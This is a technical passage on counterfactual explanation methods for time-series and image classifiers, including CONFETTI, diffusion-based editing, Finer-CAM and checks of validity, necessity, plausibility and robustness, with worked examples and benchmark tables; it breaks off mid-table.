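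### CONFETTI step by step

CONFETTI uses a CAM to decide where to look and an evolutionary search to decide what to change there. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, describe these steps:

1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour, skipping any example that the classifier labels with less than the required confidence. The user chooses this level, for example 0.51 or 0.95.
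2. Compute the neighbour's CAM, which has one value per period, and find the two adjacent periods with the highest total.
3. Copy all of the neighbour's features in this window into the original table. If the probability of the target class is still below the required level, make the window one period longer, find the best position for the new length and try again.
4. Search inside the window for a smaller set of changes. Each candidate is a mask like those in Multi-SpaCE. The search algorithm, NSGA-III, looks for masks that give high confidence, few changes and a small distance from the original, and rejects any below the required confidence.
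5. Repeat step 4 with other window lengths. The published pseudocode tries about half the original length first, then a shorter window if that worked and a longer one if it didn't.
6. Return all the solutions, and recommend the one with the best weighted sum of confidence and sparsity. The user sets the weights.

Suppose the window in the 48 × 10 example has to grow to six periods before the label changes, so step 3 copies 60 entries. Step 4 first tries a window of three periods, which has 30 entries and about a billion possible masks, so the search can test only a small sample of them. Paredes Cetina and colleagues prove that the final counterfactual never changes more entries than step 3 did, which limits it to 60 changes here. This limit does not guarantee that the search finds the smallest possible number of changes.

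The weights in step 6 only affect which solution the program recommends, so someone looking for a single entry should put all the weight on sparsity and also look through the other solutions it returns.

### How CONFETTI compares with the other methods

Paredes Cetina and colleagues compared CONFETTI with CoMTE, SETS and TSEvo on seven public datasets. For each dataset, they explained two classifiers, a plain convolutional network and a residual network. The table shows averages over the datasets. The CONFETTI results are for its sparsest setting, with a required confidence of 0.51 and all the weight on sparsity.

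| Method | Sparsity | Validity | Running time, plain network | Running time, residual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFETTI | 0.88 | 1.00 | 204 s | 335 s |
| CoMTE | 0.56 | 0.91–0.93 | 341 s | 309 s |
| SETS | 0.02 | 0.76–0.77 | 84 s | 89 s |
| TSEvo | 0.01 | 0.79–0.80 | 8,625 s | 9,127 s |

CONFETTI's perfect validity follows from its design. It only accepts a table if the target class has a probability of at least 0.51, so no other class can score higher. It could still have failed to find a counterfactual for some inputs, but it found one for every input.

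SETS and TSEvo changed nearly every entry, although both can make much smaller changes than CoMTE. Paredes Cetina and colleagues, who presented CONFETTI at the AAAI conference in 2026, attribute the SETS result to the difficulty of finding short patterns that separate the classes. The TSEvo result is more surprising, since Schlegel and Seidl list sparse counterfactuals as its strength. TSEvo's total change was more than three times CoMTE's, so tiny changes spread over the table can't explain the result. The comparison stopped TSEvo after 100 rounds, and it may have needed more to remove unnecessary changes. TSEvo already took about two and a half hours on average, so a longer search would be less practical.

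The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to CoMTE, because Paredes Cetina and colleagues ran it with only one training example per explanation, while its designers recommend trying several and keeping the best. But CoMTE has to replace whole features, so more examples would be unlikely to close the gap.

The benchmark provides little evidence about whether the results look realistic. All the methods scored 0.99 for plausibility, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. The published formula also gives a high score when the nearest real examples have a different label from the counterfactual, although according to the text a high score means they have the same label.

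### How close this comes to one feature in one period

A sparsity of 0.88 sounds high, but the number of changed entries depends on the size of the table. Multiplying the share changed by the number of entries gives these averages for each dataset, again at CONFETTI's sparsest setting:

| Dataset | Periods × features | Entries | Changed by CONFETTI | Changed by CoMTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 144 × 9 | 1,296 | 96 | 349 |
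| BasicMotions | 100 × 6 | 600 | 107 | 308 |
| Epilepsy | 207 × 3 | 621 | 111 | 335 |
| ERing | 65 × 4 | 260 | 23 | 83 |
| Libras | 45 × 2 | 90 | 14 | 68 |
| NATOPS | 51 × 24 | 1,224 | 147 | 344 |
| RacketSports | 30 × 6 | 180 | 10 | 79 |

The best result is 10 entries on RacketSports, few enough for a person to check one by one. The benchmark doesn't report how these entries are distributed, so they could be ten periods of one feature or two periods of five features. On BasicMotions, 107 entries are equivalent to about 18 full periods. An explanation of that size can narrow the search to part of the recording but can't pinpoint a single reading.

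With equal weights on confidence and sparsity, raising the required confidence from 0.51 to 0.95 increased the share of changed entries from 15% to 18–19%. The sparsest counterfactuals are therefore also the closest to the class boundary.

The decisions in these datasets may depend on many entries. A person's way of walking affects a smartwatch's readings throughout the recording, so changing one reading would hardly make the recording look like running. When a decision does depend on many entries, a long list of changes is correct.

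But copying can also make the list longer than necessary. In the pump example, lowering the vibration in period 4 from 6 to 1.5 mm/s is enough to change the label. Suppose the nearest "normal" table differs only in having a vibration of 2 mm/s in that period and a temperature of 3 in period 3. Copying the vibration lowers the "fault" score only to about 4.2, just above the limit of 4, so the label stays the same. The method has to copy the temperature as well, which lowers the score to about 3.2. The explanation then names two features, although a slightly larger change to the vibration alone would have been enough. Trying several neighbours, or letting the copied values vary within realistic limits, would reveal the shorter explanation.

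### CAMs as guides to the search

Unlike the maps in earlier sections, the CAM in CONFETTI guides a search for changes. It doesn't have to explain the decision, because the classifier checks every proposed change. A poor map can still slow the search or direct it to the wrong part of the table.

To measure how much the map helps, Paredes Cetina and colleagues ran CONFETTI without it. In this version, the search skips steps 2 and 3 and starts with a window half as long as the series.

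| | Plain network, with CAM | Plain network, without | Residual network, with CAM | Residual network, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Total change | 107 | 145 | 111 | 168 |
| Running time | 163 s | 221 s | 303 s | 384 s |

The differences in total change and running time were statistically significant, but the difference in sparsity was not. Paredes Cetina and colleagues conclude that CONFETTI also works for classifiers that have no CAM. That seems right, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the map has no effect on sparsity. The share of changed entries rose from 16% to 19% or 20%, about a fifth to a quarter more changes.

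Both classifiers in this test suit CAMs because their maps are as long as the series and need no upsampling. CONFETTI's *Feature Attribution*, part of the software's documentation, describes a map with one value per period and no separate values for each feature. The map can therefore narrow down the periods, but the search in step 4 has to find the features without it.

A coarser map could cause more trouble. In the 48 × 10 example, a reading in period 11 can appear on the stretched map as a peak at periods 20 and 21. Suppose the map has no other peak, and copying the neighbour's reading in period 11 would change the label. The window starts at the peak and grows outwards, so it doesn't reach period 11 until it is 18 periods long and contains 180 entries.

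If nothing else in the window can change the label, the search still reaches period 11 and can then discard the other 179 changes. But if copying many entries in periods 17 to 24 also changes the label, the window stops growing before it reaches period 11, and the explanation lists many entries when one would have been enough. The explanation is still valid, so checking the label wouldn't reveal the problem.

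The same thing can happen with a sharp map when the original label comes from something unusual in the original table. CONFETTI uses the neighbour's map, which shows the evidence for the neighbour's class. If a pump's table is labelled "fault" because of one vibration spike, the neighbour is a normal table with no spike, and the evidence for "normal" may have no particular location. The peak of the neighbour's map then gives little indication of where the spike is in the original table. A simple precaution would be to compute the original table's map as well and start a second search from its peak.

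The changing window length adds a smaller risk. The best four-period window may be in a different part of the series from the best two-period window. If the four-period window fails, the pseudocode tries only longer windows, so it can miss a two-period solution elsewhere.

The CAM-free version of CONFETTI avoids the first two problems only if it doesn't place its windows by some other misleading rule, and the pseudocode doesn't specify how it places them. M-CELS and Multi-SpaCE don't need a CAM, so they are better for an independent check. If they find far fewer changes, and in different periods, CONFETTI probably changed the wrong periods because of the map.

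### Restoring entries one at a time

Whichever method produced the counterfactual, a short final search can remove needless changes:

1. Put one changed entry back to its original value and run the classifier.
2. If the table still gets the target label, leave the entry restored. Otherwise, change it back.
3. Continue through all the changed entries, and repeat until a full pass restores nothing.

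For the 107 changed entries on BasicMotions, one pass takes 107 runs. At the end, every remaining change is necessary, meaning that undoing it alone would change the label. CoMTE's faster search does something similar with whole features, and Multi-SpaCE with whole stretches, but neither restores single entries. In the example with six decision trees, restoring feature A would leave B and C, which is the smallest set.

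The order in which entries are restored can affect the result. Suppose a counterfactual changes three entries, and the label changes if either the first changes or the second and third both do. Restoring the first entry first leaves two changes, while starting with the second leaves only one. Trying several random orders is therefore better than trying one, and so is starting with the changes that affect the probability least.

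A more direct test for a single decisive entry is to copy each of the neighbour's entries separately into the original table. This takes 480 runs of the classifier for the 48 × 10 example and 600 for BasicMotions. It finds every entry that changes the label when replaced alone with that neighbour's value, including any that a CAM-guided search left out. If it finds none, the next step is to repeat it with other neighbours or with the highest and lowest realistic values of each feature. Testing every pair takes 114,960 runs for the 48 × 10 example, which may still be practical with a fast classifier.

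The shortened counterfactual may look less natural than the original, because it can leave one altered reading among unaltered neighbours. Seifi and colleagues argue that people need plausible counterfactuals more than very sparse ones, and their more realistic examples got the highest interpretability ratings in a study with human participants. An engineer trying to locate a fault can use the short version to see which readings the label depends on, and the longer one to see what a normal recording might have looked like.

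## Counterfactual explanations for image classifiers

Changing one pixel in a photograph rarely means anything to a person, although changing one value in a table can be a useful explanation. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels also has about 150,000 values, and a search that adjusts them all freely tends to find changes nobody can interpret. Methods for images therefore search over larger or more natural units, such as the cells of a feature map or the pictures a generative model can produce, and the explanation can't be finer than these units.

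### Exchanging cells between two photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with two photographs. The first is the one to explain, for example a bird that the classifier labels a crested auklet. The second is a photograph from the class the user asks about, such as a red-faced cormorant. The search has four steps:

1. Compute the last layer's feature maps for both photographs.
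2. Copy one cell of the second photograph, with all its channels, over one cell of the first, and run the rest of the network. Try this for every pair of cells.
3. Keep the copy that raises the probability of the other class most.
4. Repeat, skipping copies already made, until the label changes.

The bird classifier, a VGG-16 network, has a 7 × 7 grid, so the first copy takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials. Each trial only needs to run the end of the network, and the whole search took less than two seconds per photograph.

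In a network that ends with global average pooling and one layer of weights, the best copy depends only on CAM values. Suppose there are two classes, *c* and *c′*, and write $D(i) = \mathrm{CAM}_{c'}(i) - \mathrm{CAM}_c(i)$ for the first photograph and $D'(j)$ for the same difference in the second. Copying cell *j* over cell *i* changes the gap between the class scores by

$$\frac{D'(j) - D(i)}{Z}$$

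so the search replaces the cell with the lowest *D* by the one with the highest *D′*. It has no information about what lies within a cell.

In the pump network, for example, the "fault" map is 2, 10, 6. The "normal" table from the previous section, with a vibration of 2 in period 4 and a temperature of 3 in period 3, has the map 2, 4.3, 3.3. The best copy replaces the 10 in the "fault" map with the 2 from the "normal" map, which lowers the score from 6 to 3.3 and changes the label. The explanation is "the middle cell", which, like the CAM, doesn't separate temperature from vibration. The copy also isn't equivalent to removing the vibration spike, which would lower two cells.

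For the birds, the label changed after an average of 7.4 copied cells (15% of the grid) when the other species was chosen at random and 5.3 (11%) when it was a similar one. Each cell's receptive field has a calculated width of 212 pixels in a standard 224 × 224 input, so a copied cell can carry information from almost anywhere in the photograph.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate each copy by pasting the matching patch of one photograph onto the other. The search doesn't run the classifier on the pasted picture, which can look absurd. In one example, one bird's long legs cover another bird's head. The chosen cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, but they were near the same body part in both photographs only 20% of the time. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) adds a preference for exchanging matching parts, which makes the result easier to understand, but it keeps the same grid.

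The method was tested on artificial images divided into a 3 × 3 grid, with a shape in one square, and it found the right square every time. But each cell of the feature maps covered one whole square, so the test couldn't reveal errors smaller than that.

### Masking part of the image and filling it in

A search can get below the size of a map cell by working on the image itself. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, look for a mask *z* that is 1 where the original pixels stay and 0 where other content replaces them:

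$$\phi(x, z) = z \odot x + (1 - z) \odot \hat{x}$$

Here *x̂* is the replacement content. The mask can mark either the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class score, which is close to a counterfactual, or the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. Chang and colleagues used the second kind of mask for most of their results because the first produced more stray specks. Their classifier had 1,000 classes, so there were many meaningless ways to make one of the other 999 more likely. Most of their maps therefore show which region was enough for the label, which may differ from the region that would change it.

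The search takes about a minute per image and learns a probability for each position of the mask. The mask has 56 × 56 positions, and the software stretches it to 224 × 224 by bilinear interpolation. Each position covers 4 × 4 pixels, a 64th of the area of a cell in a 7 × 7 map. The stretching also does less harm than in a CAM, because it happens before each run of the classifier, so the search tests the mask at its final size. Finer masks produced more specks outside the object, especially with a crude filling method.

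The classifier may react to a grey or blurred patch itself, as in a deletion test. Using a generative model to fill the masked region with plausible content produced fewer specks and more compact maps. But this also changes what the map measures. If the generative model can redraw a dog's ear from the rest of the head, masking the ear hardly changes the score, and the ear appears unimportant even if the classifier used it.

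These maps did badly on a standard localisation test, which compares a box drawn around the highlighted pixels with a box around the object. The error was 57.0% with the best generative filling, against 41.9% for Grad-CAM and 59.7% for a box around the whole image. This is weak evidence against the method, because a map that marks only the decisive part of an object should give too small a box. In one example, the map also included the net around a fish, which the classifier may well have used.

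The mask can be finer still. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, select one input value at a time:

1. Find the unselected value with the steepest gradient, up or down, for the target class, and add it to the mask.
2. Adjust all the selected values until the network's raw class scores resemble those of real examples from the target class.
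3. Repeat until the target class reaches the required probability.

The method works for tables as well as images, and Jung and colleagues tested it on credit data and handwritten digits. But the unusual value doesn't always have the steepest gradient. In the pump example, vibration has the same gradient in periods 2 and 4, so the method could start with either.

### How a diffusion model makes a counterfactual

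Most recent methods for photographs use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Running it repeatedly turns noise into a realistic picture. To make a counterfactual, a program adds some noise to the original photograph and steers the removal towards another class. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, do this as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph, but stop while much of it is still recognisable. They start from step 60 of a 200-step process.
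2. Estimate from the noisy image what the clean one would look like, and run the classifier on this estimate.
3. Compute the gradient of a loss that is low when the target class is likely and the image stays close to the original.
4. Select the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (the top 5% for smiles and 10% for other tasks), and widen the selection slightly.
5. Inside this region, remove a little noise and shift the result in the direction that lowers the loss. Outside it, put back the original photograph with the matching amount of noise.
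6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

Step 5 is a single formula:

$$z_{t-1} = M_t \odot \mathcal{N}(\mu_t - \Sigma_t\, g_t,\ \Sigma_t) + (1 - M_t) \odot \tilde{z}_{t-1}$$

Here $M_t$ is the region, $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts for the next image, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\tilde{z}_{t-1}$ is the noisy original. The classifier's gradient shifts the mean, and the diffusion model keeps the result looking like a photograph.

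The region can follow single pixels, but the widening turns an isolated pixel into a 5 × 5 block, so the final region may be much larger than 5% of the image. Guo and colleagues also warn that the gradients are noisy in classifiers with many classes, which can put the region in the wrong place.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates the counterfactual in a compressed version of the image, which made it 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME. It takes the editable region from a Grad-CAM map for the target class. For 256 × 256 pixel images, the last layer of its classifiers has an 8 × 8 grid. If the map comes from that layer, as is usual, the region used for smiles, which is the top 5% of pixels, has the area of about three grid cells. The edit can show fine detail inside the region, but the region's location depends largely on the classifier's coarse grid.

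They also keep only the largest connected part of the region. If a decision depends on two separate details, the edit can't change both at once unless the region covers everything between them.

### Reading the difference image

Subtracting the original image from the counterfactual gives a difference image, which shows where the pixels changed. It looks like a very sharp attribution map, but its values are changes in colour, and the size of a change may not match its effect on the classifier.

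A clean background in the difference image is also weak evidence that the region is correct. CLEAR copies the original pixels back outside the region, so the difference there is exactly zero even if the region is in the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues point out that the clean background doesn't validate the region.

Inside the region, the generative model redraws details whether or not they matter to the classifier. Repeating the process with the same random noise and regions, but without the classifier's gradient, provides a useful control. Changes that appear in both versions probably come from the generative model. Restoring one part of the original image at a time then shows which of the remaining changes are necessary for the new label.

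### Edits that change too much

Both methods almost always change the classifier's decision. MaskDiME succeeded for at least 99.4% of images in every test, including those on smiles and apparent age in CelebA face photographs, street scenes, and pairs of similar ImageNet classes such as cougar and cheetah. CLEAR succeeded for at least 99.6% of images in tests on faces and the same ImageNet pairs. A high success rate is only weak evidence that the edit is limited to what mattered to the decision.

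The average number of facial attributes that change, such as hair colour or an open mouth, is a better indication. The table gives results for smiles. The two methods' rows come from different versions of CelebA, so they aren't comparable with each other.

| Method | Where changes are allowed | Decisions changed | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME | Anywhere | 100% | 5.71 |
| MaskDiME | A fixed region | 99.7% | 2.98 |
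| MaskDiME | A region updated at every step | 100% | 2.78 |
| CLEAR | A fixed region | 93.7% | 1.57 |
| CLEAR | A region updated at every step | 99.6% | 1.30 |

MaskDiME without a region changed every decision but also altered twice as many attributes. Someone looking at one of those edits couldn't tell which of the five or six changes had affected the classifier. Some extra changes are reasonable, since a smile also moves the cheeks and often opens the mouth.

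Updating the region helps because the relevant area changes as the smile forms. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) presents RCSB, an earlier method that uses a fixed region, and *FiRe* (2026) describes RCSB's inability to adapt that region as its weakness. On the higher-quality version of CelebA, though, RCSB altered only 1.22 attributes for smiles, slightly fewer than CLEAR, so a fixed region can work well if it is in the right place.

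CLEAR also adjusts how strongly the classifier guides the image. It compares the direction of this guidance with the direction in which the generative model is moving the image. When the two conflict, it weakens the part of the guidance that opposes the model's movement. Leaving the guidance at full strength raised the number of altered attributes from 1.30 to 2.16, while removing the opposing part completely reduced the share of changed decisions to 95.6%.

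*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows randomly chosen edits of hair colour from several methods. Two older methods, DiME and ACE, changed most decisions through low-contrast alterations, which may be adversarial changes of the kind covered in the next section. SCE changed decisions reliably but often added masks and textures that made the face look unreal. The paper also scores how concentrated an edit is, using the output of a separate image encoder, from 0 if all components of that output change equally to 1 if only one changes. A single component needn't match anything a person could name, so a high score doesn't guarantee a clear explanation.

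*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) describes a method in which the user switches named concepts on or off and the model redraws the relevant parts of the image. This makes the edit easy to describe, but the list of concepts limits what the explanation can reveal. If the list has "smiling" but nothing for the corner of the mouth, the explanation can't be more specific than "smiling". The method also builds the classifier into the generative model, so it isn't suited to explaining a classifier already in use.

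### Reversing the gradients in Grad-CAM

A map can also address the counterfactual question without changing the image. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a version of Grad-CAM with the sign of every gradient reversed:

$$L_c^{\text{rev}}(i) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i)\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's counterfactual map highlights cells that count against the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" marks the dog, because removing the dog would make the network more confident about the cat. The map keeps exactly the negative values that the ordinary Grad-CAM map sets to zero, so it needs no new computation and has the same grid.

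Selvaraju and colleagues call the reversed map a counterfactual explanation, but their method doesn't produce a changed input or check that any change would alter the label. For the pump, the original map's values before the ReLU are 2/3, 10/3 and 2, all positive, so the reversed map is blank. Yet lowering one vibration reading by just over 4.5 mm/s changes the label. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes the question the reversed map answers from the contrastive question of why the network chose one class rather than another.

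### Finer-CAM: why this class and not a similar one

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, address the contrastive question. Their starting point is that maps for two similar bird species can look almost the same, because both species' scores depend on the same blue body. They therefore explain the difference between the two scores. For classes *c* and *d*, the weight of each channel becomes

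$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where γ sets how strongly to subtract the evidence for the similar class. The default is 0.6, and the method averages the results for the three most similar classes. An invented example with two map cells shows the effect:

| | Body | Wing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the predicted species | 5 | 3 |
| Evidence for the similar species | 5 | 1 |
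| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 1 | 0 | 2 |

The peak moves from the body to the wing, but with γ = 0.6 the body stays almost as bright, although it contributes nothing to the choice between the two species. Only γ = 1 explains the actual difference between the scores.

The subtraction changes the channel weights and nothing else. In the matrix notation used earlier, the stretched map before the ReLU is

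$$\mathbf{m} = U A(\mathbf{w}_c - \gamma \mathbf{w}_d)$$

with the same feature maps *A* and the same interpolation *U* as an ordinary CAM. Zhang and colleagues used a vision transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so each map cell stands for one patch. Finer-CAM can move the highlight from one patch to another, but it can't show which part of a patch mattered.

The localisation score is the share of the map's total value that falls inside a box around the object. The table gives results for CUB, a set of bird photographs, and for photographs of cars.

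| Map | Birds, ordinary | Birds, Finer-CAM | Cars, ordinary | Cars, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.582 | 0.629 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| LayerCAM | 0.625 | 0.682 | 0.581 | 0.592 |
| Score-CAM | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.575 |

The score rose in all 18 comparisons, which included aircraft photographs and a second network, by between 0.2 and 5.7 percentage points. But each box surrounds the whole object, so a map that covered the entire bird and no background would get a perfect score. The improvement therefore shows that less of the map fell on the background, but not that Finer-CAM found the wing.

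A second test, closer to the method's purpose, removes the top 5% of pixels and measures how much more confidence falls for the predicted class than for the similar class. On a larger set of bird photographs, this difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM, rising to 0.198 when Finer-CAM compared the predicted class only with the classifier's second choice. The gains are modest, and the test measures what the method was designed to improve, but the results suggest that the new highlights help to separate the classes.

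The explanation depends on which other class is chosen. For one yellow bird, comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back respectively. Averaging over all three mixes these explanations, so a person with a specific alternative in mind should compare with that class alone. Eshghi and colleagues note that the method works best when the other class is a plausible visual alternative. In many cases where the classifier's prediction is wrong, the method does not help.

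A sensor classifier with two classes has only one comparison, "fault" against "normal". The user can apply an input-level method such as integrated gradients to the difference between the two scores to ask a more specific question and locate the relevant part of the input more precisely.

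## Checking a counterfactual before relying on it

The checks below start with the easiest, a single run of the classifier, and end with studies of human readers. A counterfactual that fails an early check usually needs to be fixed before the later checks are worth doing.

### Rerunning the classifier

To check a counterfactual, a user can save the changed table, reload it and run it through the whole system that produced the original label. The counterfactual fails if the old label comes back. Rounding, a cut-off or a search that ran out of steps can all cause this failure.

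Preprocessing can also change a counterfactual's effect. Suppose the pump's software divides each feature by its highest value before the network receives it. The temperatures 3, 3, 12, 3, 3, 0 become 0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0. If an engineer lowers the 12 to 3, the highest value is now 3, and the network receives 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The changed reading is still 1, while the four unchanged readings of 3 have risen from 0.25 to 1. A change found by searching the rescaled values can therefore have a different effect when it is made to the original temperatures.

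The new label should also be the intended one. The validity score that Paredes Cetina and colleagues used for CONFETTI counts any change of label, whereas Zheng and colleagues count only a change to the target class. A search for "normal" that ends at "sensor error" is therefore valid only under the first definition. The probability of the new label is also worth recording, because a table with a probability of 0.51 is barely in its new class.

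### Which changes are necessary and which are sufficient

A change is necessary if undoing only that change brings back the old label. It is sufficient if making only that change to the original table gives the new label. Each test takes one run per changed entry, so applying both tests to ten changes takes 20 runs.

The table below applies both tests to two versions of the pump example, where a score above 4 means "fault". In version A, the vibration in period 4 is 6, as before, and the counterfactual lowers it to 2. In version B, the vibration is 3, and the counterfactual lowers it to 0. Both counterfactuals also lower the temperature in period 3 from 12 to 3.

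| Changes made | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00, fault | 4.67, fault |
| Temperature only | 5.00, fault | 3.67, normal |
| Vibration only | 4.22, fault | 3.33, normal |
| Both | 3.22, normal | 2.33, normal |

In version A, both changes are necessary and neither is sufficient. In version B, the correct explanation is that lowering either reading is enough. Neither change is necessary, because undoing one leaves the other in place. Someone who only tried undoing the changes one at a time would therefore conclude that neither reading mattered. The step-by-step restoring search described earlier would keep one of the changes, making it look decisive.

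The two tests together have four possible results:

| Undoing it brings back the old label | Making it alone gives the new label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It decides the label by itself |
| Yes | No | It works only with other changes |
| No | Yes | It is one of several alternatives |
| No | No | It is superfluous, or part of an alternative combination |

A change can fail both tests and still help change the label. Suppose a counterfactual changes entries A, B, C and D, and the label changes if A and B both change or if C and D both do. Making any one change alone doesn't change the label, and undoing any one doesn't change it back, but each belongs to a pair that is enough to change it. Restoring entries in several random orders would reveal both pairs.

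Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use "sufficient" in a stricter sense. They ask whether an entry's present value is enough to keep the present label, whatever values the other entries take. Because few entries pass such a test completely, they measure two shares:

- α is the share of alternative values for the entry that change the label while everything else stays the same.
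- β is the share of cases in which the label stays the same when the entry keeps its value and the others vary.

In their example, a classifier gives the label 1 if $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5, and all three values are 1. Changing $x_1$ to 0 lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.2 and changes the label, while changing only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ to 0 lowers it to 0.5 and keeps the label. But $x_1$ isn't enough to produce the label by itself, because the score is 0.4 when the other two are 0. An entry can therefore be the only one that changes the label on its own and still need the others to keep it.

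The same idea can be used to check an attribution map, by running one search that can change only the entries the map highlights and another that can change only the remaining entries. Mothilal and Tan did this for SHAP and for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. On three datasets about income and credit, the top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the datasets, searches that could not change the three top-ranked features found more counterfactuals than searches that could change only top-ranked ones. Part of that gap may arise because a search with more features to change has more ways to succeed. A fairer comparison would limit the search that excludes top-ranked features to the same number of features as the other search, chosen at random.

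### Changes too small to mean anything

A counterfactual can pass all of these tests and still be an adversarial example, whose label depends on a change too small to mean anything. This can happen because a classifier adds up many entries. Suppose that in the 48 × 10 table, each of the 480 readings raises the "fault" score by 0.05 per unit, and the score has to fall by 2.4. Here are two ways to do it:

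| | Change per entry | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one reading | 48 | 48 | 2,304 |
| Lower all 480 readings | 0.1 | 48 | 4.8 |

The two counterfactuals have the same absolute distance from the original input, but the second has a much smaller squared distance. If the sensors are only accurate to within 0.3 units, the second counterfactual describes a difference they couldn't measure. Deep networks are nonlinear, but they behave almost linearly over small changes. Their weights also differ in sign, so some entries increase and others decrease, and the changes look like noise when plotted.

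One test is to round the changed table to the precision of the sensors and run the classifier again. If the old label returns, the counterfactual depended on detail that real readings wouldn't contain. Light smoothing over time is a similar test, but it can remove a real spike that lasts one period.

A separately trained classifier can provide another check. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compute an "oracle score" by multiplying the target-class probability from the original classifier by the probability from a different kind of classifier. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.18. A low score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong. The original classifier may rely on a fragile pattern that the other one ignores, in which case the counterfactual has exposed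 a fault in the original classifier.

### Changes that could not happen alone

A counterfactual can propose a change that is large enough to notice but impossible to make on its own. For example, a bank's classifier might read a customer's balance at the end of each month, and a counterfactual might raise only the second balance.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original balance | 1,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,100 |
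| Counterfactual | 1,000 | 1,700 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Customer saves 500 more in month 2 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,400 | 1,600 |

For the counterfactual to come true, the customer would have to deposit an extra 500 in month 2 and withdraw it in month 3. A customer who left the money in the account would have the balances in the last row, and the classifier might label that row differently. Schlegel and Seidl cite this dependence between periods as one reason counterfactuals are harder to compute for time series than for ordinary tables.

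Features can depend on each other. Radar, for example, measures a hand's distance from the sensor and its speed towards it, and Seifi and colleagues argue that changing one without the other gives a movement no hand could make. One can check for this by listing the known relationships between features, such as how payments change a balance, and recomputing every value that depends on the changed one. The counterfactual fails if the model still gives the recomputed input its original label.

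An impossible table can still help show what a classifier responds to. But the classifier's training data contained no such tables, so its response to them may be erratic. A realistic version that gets the same label is better evidence.

### What plausibility scores measure

Plausibility scores are meant to automate this judgement, but they can give very different results for the same method. In CONFETTI's benchmark, TSEvo and every other method scored 0.99. That score is based on the labels of the five training examples most similar to each counterfactual. Seifi and colleagues used a different score on radar data and judged only 3.1% of TSEvo's counterfactuals plausible.

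The score summarises each series by its averages, its changes over time and the correlations between its features. A counterfactual counts as plausible if it passes two tests. First, a set of isolation forests, which flag examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest, must classify it as normal. Second, its distance from the training data must fall within the range that covers 90% of the distances between training examples.

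The radar data contained five hand gestures, including a push and a left swipe. GenFacts is Seifi and colleagues' own method. The last column comes from human raters, whose task is described later.

| Method | Label changed | Plausible | Distance from original | Rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 100% | 68.8% | 63.4 | 38.6% |
| TSEvo | 100% | 3.1% | 50.6 | 3.4% |
| CFProto | 52.5% | 0% | 1.8 | 2.1% |
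| SPARCE | 94.5% | 0% | 450.6 | 9.7% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 100% | 71.9% | 28.8 | 5.5% |
| GenFacts | 100% | 87.5% | 97.5 | 90.4% |

CFProto made the smallest changes, and they were never plausible. But larger changes don't guarantee realism, since SPARCE's were by far the largest and weren't plausible either.

Seifi and colleagues report a plausibility gain of 18.7 percentage points for GenFacts over CoMTE. Its lead over Multi-SpaCE, the next-best method, is 15.6 points. All six plausibility scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each was calculated from only 32 counterfactuals. If so, GenFacts beat Multi-SpaCE by five counterfactuals, which could be partly luck. Multi-SpaCE's counterfactuals also stayed much closer to the original gestures.

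Anyone who uses a plausibility score should first test it on tables whose plausibility is already known. Nearly all real tables kept out of training should pass, and most deliberately spoiled ones, such as those with the temperature and vibration rows swapped, should fail. If both kinds get the same score, the score can't be used to judge whether a counterfactual is plausible.

### Adding noise

Sensor readings vary slightly each time, so a useful counterfactual should keep its new label when they do. A simple test is to make 100 copies of the changed table, add noise of the size the sensors normally produce, and count how many copies keep the target label. The original table needs the same test. If its label also changes in many of the copies, the original table was already close to the decision boundary, and no counterfactual near it can be very stable.

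Zheng and colleagues compared their method, TimeX++, with four others and included a noise test in the comparison. TimeX++ trains one network to select which entries may change and another to set their new values, so it needs no new search for each input. They used six datasets and a transformer as the classifier. The table shows the results for artificial series with four classes, 200 periods and four features.

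| Method | Target label reached | Average target probability | Entries changed | Average change per entry |
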